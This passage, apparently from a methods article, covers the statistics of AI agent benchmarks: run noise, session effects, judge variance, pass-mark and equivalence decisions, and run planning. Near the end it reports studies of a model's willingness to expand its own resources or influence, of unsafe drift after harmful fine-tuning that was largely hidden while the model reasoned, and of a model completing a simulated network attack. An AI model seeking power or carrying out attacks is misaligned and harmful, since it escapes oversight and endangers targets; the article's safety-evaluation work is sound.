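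The beta-binomial fitted both suites markedly better, which was interpreted as high overdispersion. The agents' rankings hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Overdispersion makes results noisier without favouring any agent, so the order stays about the same while the intervals widen, and comparisons between agents with similar scores become less certain.

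*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, including Buran and Čadek, 2026) applied the same kind of statistical model to software security. All the authors had ties to AISLE, a security company, and the benchmark consists of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found. Ten AI models searched for each vulnerability four times, both with and without background notes. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts unseen results, the beta-binomial beat a model that assumes independent draws by 155 units, with a standard error of 21. Simecek and colleagues take this as confirmation that repeated runs are correlated.

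The apparent overdispersion may also come from the Rasch model, which gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty, so it can't describe an agent that is unusually good at one kind of task. If the model predicts a 50% chance of passing a task that the agent always passes, four passes out of four look overdispersed, even though the runs may be independent. The estimate of κ reflects both this misfit and any real dependence between runs. When Simecek and colleagues let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones, the version with independent draws improved by 45 units, so some of the apparent overdispersion probably was misfit. A κ from such a study is a reason to widen intervals for ability, but it doesn't measure how much sessions differ.

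### When a whole session shifts

If success rates change separately for each task, the changes partly cancel across a suite. A slow service shifts the success rates of many tasks in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't average that out. The unexpectedly large variation between full runs of LiveMCPBench may have had a similar cause.

Take the opening section's example suite of 100 tasks, with the fixed suite as the target, and suppose that each session also moves the whole score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points:

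| Design | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 full runs, if sessions did not differ | ± 2.9 |
| 5 full runs in one session | ± 4.9 |
| 20 full runs in one session | ± 4.2 |
| 5 full runs in five sessions | ± 3.4 |
| 20 full runs in five sessions | ± 2.3 |

Five full runs on five different days are more precise than twenty on one day, for a quarter of the cost in runs.

The 2 points are an assumption, and good measurements are scarce. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times at each measurement point. The average score varied noticeably between days of the week, and the time-of-day pattern differed by weekday, but this was one model on one task. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 over five days and found faster responses at the weekend but a fairly stable average result. Anthropic's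 *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because response times do too, but calls the observation anecdotal.

*GardenBench* (2026) tracked current models daily in the second half of August 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 fluctuated most. The paper suggests that models may improve and degrade after release. Daily scores alone can't establish that, because run noise would make them fluctuate even if the model and service stayed the same.

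Even the date can affect scores, because some systems insert it into a hidden part of the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with different dates, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.78% of the average, or about half a point for a model that scores 65%. The figure was 0.61% when the number of requests processed together changed, and 0.48% between types of graphics processor. Technical differences like these help explain why a temperature of 0 doesn't make results repeatable, as Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents.

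### Memory and time limits

Memory and time limits can have much larger effects. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, from strict enforcement of the suite's specifications to no cap. Under strict enforcement, the system stopped any program whose memory use exceeded the specified amount, even briefly. As the limits loosened, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

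Raising resources to three times the specified amount cut errors to 2.1% but didn't change the score significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than errors fell, because the extra resources made the task itself easier by letting agents install large software packages or run memory-hungry programs. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the setups are documented and match.

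*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that removing the memory and time limits raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks on which the models repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but which they solved reliably without them. Repeated runs mislead most on these tasks, because a model that fails every run appears unable to do the task.

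Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed runs on their repaired version of the suite timed out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap closed when both had 32 times the standard time limit. Under the standard limit, the slower program would have scored lower in every session.

### Judges and prompt wordings

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much error comes from choices that evaluators usually make once and then keep. One experiment used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four models, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The main contributions to the variance of the average rating were:

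| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording by itself | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls with the same settings | under 0.5% |

In this experiment and another on political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Repeating the calls would have helped very little. Running each combination of three judges and three wordings once cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. The complete design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%.

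More data can make a single-judge interval less trustworthy. Messing tested this on matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With 100 matches, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average of the whole panel about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around one judge's opinion.

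The panel average can also be wrong, because judges can share an error. Messing notes that checking whether they are correct requires outside evidence, such as human labels. The percentages are rough, because three judges give only a crude estimate of how much judges in general differ.

Wording mattered little on MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and had many responses cut off before the answer. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so the result depends on which wordings a researcher accepts as equivalent.

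Messing also reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, whose published intervals cover only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks with one agent program. Those intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate after he included task noise and differences between agent programs.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a cheap model on about 100 equivalent wordings, then finding the smallest sample of wordings whose average and variance nearly always match those of the full set to within 0.01. The number differed between models and between datasets. A small Llama model gave a safe estimate of the number needed for a larger one, but this is weak evidence for models from other families. An evaluator who plans five runs per task can use a different wording for each full run without adding runs. The score is then an average over wordings,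 and the spread between runs includes the effect of wording.

### Practical checks

The simplest precaution is to spread the runs over several days and machines. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic's Terminal-Bench result for Claude Opus 4.6 came from 5 to 15 runs per task in staggered batches. If an evaluation compares models, each session should include all of them, so that a shift that affects the whole session cancels out. In their main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination of agent and model. But they ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so the measured difference includes any change in the service between those days.

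The evaluator should record each session's time, provider, model version, machine, resource limits, prompt and judge, along with any infrastructure errors. Conditions can change unexpectedly. In *Unsatz* (2026), an evaluation of scientific discovery by AI agents, the researchers moved 34 of 80 repeat attempts to another provider after their accounts ran out of credit. The evaluator should also record missing tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

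With at least two runs per task in each of several sessions, the evaluator can estimate ρ by comparing how often two runs of the same task disagree within a session and across sessions. If they disagree 18% of the time within a session and 20% across sessions, ρ is about 1 − 0.18/0.20 = 0.1. Small samples make such estimates unstable. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026), a medical statistics paper, found that in simulations with 30 small groups of results, one formula for the uncertainty of ρ gave impossible negative variances up to 14% of the time.

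An evaluator can check for session effects on the whole score by comparing the spread of the session averages with the spread expected from run noise alone. In the 100-task example, run noise alone would give the averages of sessions with four full runs a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Session effects with a standard deviation of 2 points would raise it to 2.6. With only five sessions, a test at the 5% level would detect this increase less than half the time, so a negative result from a few sessions is weak evidence that the runs are independent.

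Another check is to compare a model with itself, using the same procedure as the real comparison. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, did this in effect when it removed components that ran after the diagnosis and couldn't change it. The scores still moved by up to 2.40 points, which could have been mistaken for the effect of a component. If the real comparison will run the models in separate sessions, the self-comparison needs separate sessions too. With five full runs on each side and the 2-point session effect, an evaluator who allowed only for run noise would find a "significant" difference between a model and itself about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

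These tests won't detect errors that repeat on every run. To find them, the evaluator has to change whatever the runs share, for example by having another judge or a person regrade the stored answers. To find broken tasks, Buchanan and colleagues rerun a solution known to be correct. In their audit, that solution failed on every task broken by outside changes.

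## How many runs does a decision near a pass mark need?

Some decisions depend on whether a model's score passes a set mark. For example, a company may release a model only if it scores above 50% on the company's suite, or a developer may add safeguards once a model passes half of a set of dangerous tasks. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how far the model's true score is from the mark, which nobody knows beforehand. For now, we assume that the suite is fixed, the runs are independent and the run variance is known.

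The *false-positive rate*, α, is the probability that the evaluator declares a model above the mark when its true score is exactly at the mark. *Power* is the probability that the evaluator declares a model above the mark when its true score is above it by a stated distance. The same evaluation can have high power for a distance of 10 points and almost none for 1 point, so a power figure means little without the distance.

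Let σ be the standard deviation of the score of one full run and d the distance from the mark. The average of n full runs has a standard error of σ/√n. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the evaluator demands an average at least 1.645 standard errors above the mark, because luck alone produces that much only 5% of the time. For 80% power, the true score must lie another 0.84 standard errors above this cutoff, because luck pulls the average down by more than that 20% of the time. The distance has to cover both stretches:

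$$d = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 6.18. A suite of 50 coin-flip tasks has a σ of 7.07 points, which gives these numbers:

| Distance from the mark (points) | Full runs for 80% power | Power with only 4 full runs | Chance that a 4-run average lands on the wrong side of the mark |
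|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 13 | 41% | 8% |
| 2 | 78 | 14% | 29% |
| 1 | 310 | 9% | 39% |

Halving the distance quadruples the number of runs. At 1 point, the 310 full runs amount to 15,500 attempts at single tasks.

An evaluator who applies the σ of 2.0 points from the earlier example's saturated suite to the coin-flip suite will calculate that one full run is enough at a distance of 5 points, but one run has only 17% power. If the evaluator also uses that σ to set the cutoff, a model exactly at the pass mark will clear the cutoff about a third of the time instead of 5%.

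If the pass mark applies to performance on new tasks, more runs can't reduce task noise. In the opening section's example with 100 tasks, task noise alone gives a standard error of 3.6 points, so no number of runs will give 80% power unless the model's true score is at least about 9 points above the mark.

### When the true score is at the mark

As the distance between the true score and the pass mark shrinks to zero, the number of runs the formula requires grows without limit. If the true score is exactly at the mark, no number of runs can settle the decision, because the average is about equally likely to fall on either side.

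The practical solution is to choose a *margin* around the mark within which either decision is acceptable. If a company would not mind releasing a model that is 3 points short, or holding back one that is 3 points over, it needs adequate power only for models at least 3 points from the mark. On the coin-flip suite, 35 full runs give 80% power at that distance.

The evaluator can then give one of three verdicts. Take the average plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, which is a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies above the mark, the verdict is "above". If all of it lies below, the verdict is "below". Otherwise the result is unresolved. With 13 full runs of the coin-flip suite, the chances are:

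| True score | Above | Unresolved | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mark | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 2 points above | 27% | 73% | 0.4% |
| 5 points above | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points above | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a yes or no is required, the evaluator can pass the model if its average score is above the mark and fail it if the average is below. With 16 full runs, the chance of a wrong decision is 5% when the model's true score is 3 points from the mark. This rule needs 16 runs rather than 35 because it does not try to limit errors when the true score is closer to the mark.

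Calibration laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. *Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity* (2021), from the electronic test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, puts a *guard band* on each side of the permitted limit. A result outside the bands is a pass or a fail, and one inside them is a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail", depending on which side of the limit it falls. From a conditional result, the customer learns which verdict the evidence favors and that the evidence isn't conclusive.

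BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* allows for inconclusive results but explicitly gives no rule for acting on them. An organisation that uses AI evaluations has to set its own rule, preferably before it sees a result. The rule might be to do more runs, or to treat an inconclusive result as a fail.

A second round of runs is a reasonable option, and iTeh's *Statistical methods*, a summary of a standard on such tests, includes a two-stage procedure meant to reduce wrong decisions. But the evaluator has to plan for the second test. Testing after 13 full runs, adding 13 more if the result is unresolved and testing again with the same cutoff raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

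### Showing that two scores are the same

An unresolved comparison does not show that two models are equally good. To show that, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*, which usually consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the new model is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. Both succeed when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

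Suppose two versions of a model are equal on the coin-flip suite, and an evaluator wants to show that their true scores differ by less than 3 points. The variance of the difference is twice that of one score. Both one-sided tests must succeed, so for the pair to have 80% power, each can fail only 10% of the time, which raises $z_\beta$ from 0.84 to 1.28. The evaluator therefore needs 96 full runs of each version.

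Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, and developers often describe the loss of quality as negligible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims and found none that stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single task. Most fell into what Singh calls a gray zone, showing neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. The share was 69% among older community models and 78% among newer ones from a single vendor.

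The planning formula in that paper underestimates the number of problems needed. In one example, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school mathematics problems, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give 80% power to show equivalence within 2 points if there is no true difference. The calculation uses 0.84, the value for one test, but showing equivalence requires two tests to succeed. With 2,730 problems, the power is therefore about 60%, and reaching 80% takes nearly 3,800.

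Some researchers don't set an equivalence margin in advance and instead report the smallest margin their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivially small effect statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that such a bound rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand which effects were too small to matter. In one replication with 33 cases, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper rightly treats that result as inconclusive. Readers can compare the bound with a margin, but they have to choose that margin themselves.

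Near the ceiling, a margin in percentage points can make very different models count as equivalent. With a 2-point margin, enough runs would show that a model scoring 98% is equivalent to one scoring 99.3%, even though the first fails almost three times as often. On a saturated suite, the evaluator should state the margin as a ratio of failure rates or in log-odds.

### Deciding about one task

Some decisions depend on whether an agent succeeds at a single task more than half the time. Evaluators sometimes run the task five times and go by the majority. If the true success rate is 0.6, the agent fails at least three of the five runs 32% of the time, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the rate is below one half. If the rate is 0.9, this happens less than 1% of the time.

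| Success rate | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 25 is wrong | Runs for an error of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.3% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 15% | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 41% | 31% | about 270 |

A majority vote never returns "unresolved". With the three verdicts and a 5% error rate on each side, five runs can support a conclusion only if they all agree. A task with a 50% success rate passes all five runs 3% of the time, but passes at least four 19% of the time. Under this rule, a task with a success rate of 0.6 would be unresolved 91% of the time, and a task at 0.9 would be unresolved 41% of the time, because one failure in five is common at that rate. Eight runs are enough for the task at 0.9, with seven or more passes counting as "above", while the task at 0.6 needs about 155 runs.

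A task needs more runs the closer its success rate is to the pass mark, which need not be one half. If the pass mark is 0.95, seven runs give 80% power to show that a task with a success rate of 0.6 falls short. The task at 0.9 needs about 150 runs for the same power, although its run variance is much smaller.

### Comparing two agents

When two systems each get n full runs, the difference between their averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Researchers usually allow for a difference in either direction, so they replace 1.645 with 1.96. The number of full runs per system is then

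$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the true difference.

Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula for coding agents. Their 60,000 agent runs amount to ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve configurations, and the median standard deviation between full runs was 1.5 points. The formula gives 15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or 9 full runs per agent, for a 2-point difference. It gives 35.3, or 36 full runs, for a 1-point difference. Both results match their published figures. Evaluators usually have to estimate σ from the same runs, which adds about one run per agent.

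A leaderboard with one run per agent falls far short of this. If two agents are equally good and σ is 1.5 points, their single-run scores will differ by more than 2 points 35% of the time and more than 3 points 16% of the time. These figures support the warning by Bjarnason and colleagues that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

The reported ranges, from 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst run, seem more alarming than the standard deviations but contain much the same information. The range of ten normally distributed results averages about three standard deviations. The range illustrates run noise vividly, but it is a poor basis for planning because it tends to grow with the number of runs.

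Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.5 points at the models' recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues note that the variation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose, but the rise may well be due to chance. Pooled over the six pairs of settings, the variance was 1.46 times as high at temperature 0, and a ratio at least that far from 1, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six. The evidence that the noise persisted is stronger, and it leaves no reason to expect a single run at temperature 0 to be enough.

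Their data also show that ten runs can settle one comparison and leave another unresolved. In the same agent software, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, a difference so large that it hardly needs a statistical test. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and 63.8%. If that 0.3-point difference were real, detecting it would take about 330 full runs at each setting. Ten runs are still enough to support the claim that changing the temperature moved Devstral-2's average on these tasks by less than 2 points, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +1.4 points.

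All these counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine runs per agent can show that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not how the two would compare on 500 other software problems. The distinction matters little for closely related models, because almost all the task noise cancels, but it can matter a great deal for unrelated ones. If the between-task variance of the difference were 0.085, the rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the LeetCode problems, task noise alone would give a standard error of 1.3 points. Even with unlimited runs, the comparison would have less than 80% power to detect a true difference below about 3.7 points.

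Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used 52 runs of each combination of agent and model to form every possible three-run average. When they compared two agents on the same model using these averages, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. Separating the agents would take roughly 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. They point out that they calculated these counts from gaps chosen after seeing the data, and that a planned comparison should use the smallest difference that would change a decision. This advice also applies to pass marks, because an evaluator who plans from the gap in a pilot will schedule too few runs if luck made the gap large.

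The same study shows that the number of runs needed depends on the decision. A team that only wants a good program can run an agent three times, reject results that break the rules and keep the best of the rest. This reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, although three runs were too few to rank the agents.

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, recommend at least two runs. They tested eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. In 10 of 12 cases, a single-run ranking put at least one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority of the three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. However, the majority ranking includes the runs being compared with it, which raises their agreement, and that agreement doesn't show that the majority was right. Two runs are better than one, but the study doesn't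 establish that two are enough for any particular gap.

The smallest change an evaluation can detect also depends on how close the model's score is to the ceiling. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures whether further training makes a model behave less safely. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model declines opportunities to expand its own resources or influence. The smallest change detectable with 80% power was about 3 points for a model that gave the safe answer 95% of the time, and up to 11 points for one that gave it 63% of the time.

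The two measurements are about equally sensitive in log-odds, where a fall from 95% to 92% is 0.50 and a fall from 63% to 52% is 0.45. The first model, which is near the ceiling, looks much easier to monitor only because the falls are measured in percentage points.

Kaplan's experiment also shows that a precise null result may not hold in other settings. After training on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, the first model gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse. Compression of the percentage scale can't explain this, since the two changes are about 0.3 and 1.5 in log-odds. The reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers, so more runs with reasoning on would only have measured the small effect more precisely.

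### Three successes in ten, then six in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of this Anthropic model was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended one.

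AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. These attempts are too few to show whether the newer checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. (This is the p-value of *Fisher's exact test*, which counts the possible ways to divide the successes.)

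Ten attempts each could hardly have resolved it. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the exact test would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. For 80% power, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.45\times0.55}+0.84\sqrt{0.3\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\right)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 42$$

attempts for each checkpoint, where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The exact test is somewhat stricter and needs about 49.

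AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger, and it had more evidence than this comparison. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, which the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at that simulation, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard. The steps completed in each attempt would probably be more informative than the count of full successes, because an attempt that stops at step 30 differs from one that stops at step 5.

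Some conclusions don't require comparing success rates. For example, one genuine success is enough to show that a model can finish the simulation. The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate also matters less if an attacker can try again. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher rate.

### The estimate or the bound?

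A developer's safety policy might say that extra safeguards apply once a model's success rate on such a test exceeds 50%. The 50% is only an illustration and not a threshold that AISI uses. Whether the model has crossed it depends on how the policy treats uncertainty:

| Rule, with a 5% error rate where it applies | 3 successes in 10 | 6 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed if the estimate is above 50% | Not crossed | Crossed |
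| Crossed only if the lower bound is above 50% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the upper bound is below 50% | Crossed | Crossed |

With ten attempts, the verdict depends more on the rule than on the result. The first rule is simple and favours neither side, but it is a weak safeguard near the pass mark. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, calls it "simple acceptance" or "shared risk" and warns that the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% when a result is at the limit.

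The right choice depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is k times as bad as a false alarm. Expected harm is lowest if the developer adds safeguards whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + k). If the errors are equally bad, that probability is one half, and with no other information about the model, the developer should add safeguards whenever the estimate is above the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the probability is 5%, and the developer should follow the upper-bound rule, adding safeguards unless the score is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. A developer who uses only the estimate is therefore implicitly treating the two errors as equally bad.

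ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), the international guide to measurement, takes the same approach. It lets the tester set acceptance limits to balance the *consumer's risk* of accepting a faulty item against the *producer's risk* of rejecting a good one. The calculation above is cruder than a real policy would be, because it treats every miss as equally serious. A model half a point over a threshold is hardly more dangerous than one half a point under it, and a margin allows for that.

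The rules also give developers different incentives. If a model counts as dangerous only when the lower bound is above the threshold, a small evaluation helps the developer, because the lower bound of a wide interval is rarely that high. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer has to do enough runs to show that the model is below the threshold. With ten attempts and a threshold of 50%, the upper bound is below the threshold only if the model succeeds at most once. That happens 15% of the time for a model with a true success rate of 30%. With 42 attempts, the same model's upper bound would be below the threshold more than 80% of the time.

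For a dangerous capability, the upper bound is the better default. A false alarm usually leads to more testing or unnecessary safeguards, and more runs can correct it, whereas a miss can put a dangerous model into use. For a claim of merit, such as meeting a release criterion for reliability, the lower bound is the cautious choice. Both choices put the burden of proof on the party that wants to deploy the model.

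In safety monitoring, where the test looks for a harmful change, the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power allow a miss rate four times the false-alarm rate. Kaplan notes that a monitor should use higher power if missing an unsafe model is the worse error. For a two-sided test at the same 5% level, 90% power takes 34% more runs than 80% power, and 95% power takes 66% more.

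## How can runs be planned before the variance is known?

The formula for a decision near a pass mark needs σ, the standard deviation of one full run, which an evaluator who has never run the suite doesn't know. The methods below are ordered by how much they assume.

If a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This eliminates run noise, so the number of runs needs no planning.

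### The worst case

A pass-or-fail task has a run variance of at most 0.25. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of one full run of N tasks is therefore at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt N},$$

which is 7.1 points for 50 tasks and 2.2 points for 500. To guarantee a standard error of 1 point, an evaluator needs 50 full runs of the smaller suite or 5 of the larger one, which is 2,500 single-task runs either way. A standard error of 2 points takes 625.

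This bound requires no pilot or guess about difficulty, but it assumes that every task has a 50% chance of success. The measurements described earlier suggest that a 50-task suite with a score of 50% may need as few as 3 full runs instead of the 50 that the bound gives. An evaluator who has the budget for all 50 full runs (2,500 task runs) can simply do them.

### A pilot on the harder suite

A pilot has to use tasks from the suite that the evaluator is planning for. If that suite is large, the evaluator can sort its tasks by expected difficulty, for example by the time they take people, and draw some at random from each group. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, and the evaluator runs 20 from each of three groups twice:

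| Group | Tasks in the suite | Pilot tasks whose result changed | Estimated run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 1 of 20 | 0.025 |
| Medium | 150 | 6 of 20 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 50 | 8 of 20 | 0.20 |

Each group's estimate has to be weighted by the group's size, which gives 0.6 × 0.025 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08. The plain average, 0.125, is too high because the pilot contains too many hard tasks. Getting a standard error of 1 point then takes 0.08/(500 × 0.0001) = 1.6 full runs, which rounds up to two. But the estimate of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.022, and an evaluator who plans from the estimate alone will do too few runs about half the time. Planning from 0.108, which is 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, reduces that risk to about 10% and requires three full runs. Poor difficulty labels make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as the tasks within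 each group are drawn at random.

Estimates for single tasks need more care, because five passes out of five give an estimated variance of zero. A *prior* prevents this. It is a probability distribution for the success rate before the pilot, and a beta distribution with parameters a and b works like a passes and b fails added to the real results. After S passes in m runs, the expected run variance of the task is

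$$\tilde v = \frac{(S+a)(m-S+b)}{(m+a+b)(m+a+b+1)}.$$

With a Beta prior of a = b = 1, which treats all success rates as equally likely, five passes out of five give an estimated variance of 0.107. With a = b = 0.5, the estimate is 0.065. If the true success rate is 0.98, the variance is 0.0196, so both estimates are more than three times too high.

A better prior uses the results of the other tasks. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that all success rates in a suite come from one beta distribution, and they estimate its mean and spread (measured by the ICC) from the whole pilot. If most tasks have no failures in the pilot, success rates near 1 are common in the estimated distribution, and each of those tasks gets an estimated variance that is small but not zero.

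### Recalculating the total after the pilot

The statistician Charles Stein published a two-stage design in 1945 that gives an interval of a chosen width when the variance is unknown. The evaluator does $n_0$ full runs, calculates the standard deviation s of their scores, and sets the total number for an interval of ± h to

$$n = \max\left(n_0,\ \frac{t^2 s^2}{h^2}\right).$$

Here t replaces the usual 1.96 to allow for the error in s. It is 2.78 after five pilot runs and 2.26 after ten, which raises the total number of runs by a factor of 2.0 or 1.33, respectively. For normally distributed scores, the guarantee is exact if the final interval also uses the s from the pilot.

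Five runs give an imprecise estimate of the variance if only the total scores are used. For a suite with 40 tasks at a success rate of 0.98 and 10 at 0.5, five full runs estimate the variance with a relative error of about 71% from the totals, but only 14% from the individual task results.

Clinical trials use the same idea, called *sample-size re-estimation*. Trial statisticians often recalculate the sample size from the variance alone, without looking at which treatment is ahead, because recalculating this way hardly affects the false-positive rate. An evaluator comparing two models can likewise choose the number of runs from their average run variance and wait until all the runs are finished to compare their scores.

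### Stopping when the result is clear

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. But if an evaluator tests for a significant difference after every run and stops as soon as one appears, false positives become more likely. Each test is another chance for a significant result to arise by luck, and stopping makes that result final. With no limit on the number of tests, two equally good models will eventually differ "significantly".

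In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the usual methods produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of simulations, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same methods produced false claims in less than 4% of simulations.

The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks and make each one stricter. The table gives standard values for equally spaced checks of normally distributed scores. *Pocock's cutoff*, from 1977, is the number of standard errors a result must reach at every check to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

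| Planned checks | False positives with a cutoff of 1.96 | Pocock's cutoff | Runs if the evaluation never stops early, relative to one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 | 1.30 |

The last column shows how many extra runs an evaluator may need at 80% power. With five checks, this is 23% more than a fixed design if the difference is small, but the evaluator can stop much earlier if the difference is large.

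*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to the results of 206 models that answer questions about images. The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models were more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set of about 14,400. Measuring a single score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the questions. Measuring scores to within 2 points took 50% of the questions, or 30% when models clearly below a pass mark of 60 points were dropped early.

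They report no measured error rates, however, and didn't correct for testing many pairs. Their method separated 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. That comparison isn't evidence of efficiency, since their method could use all 14,400 questions.

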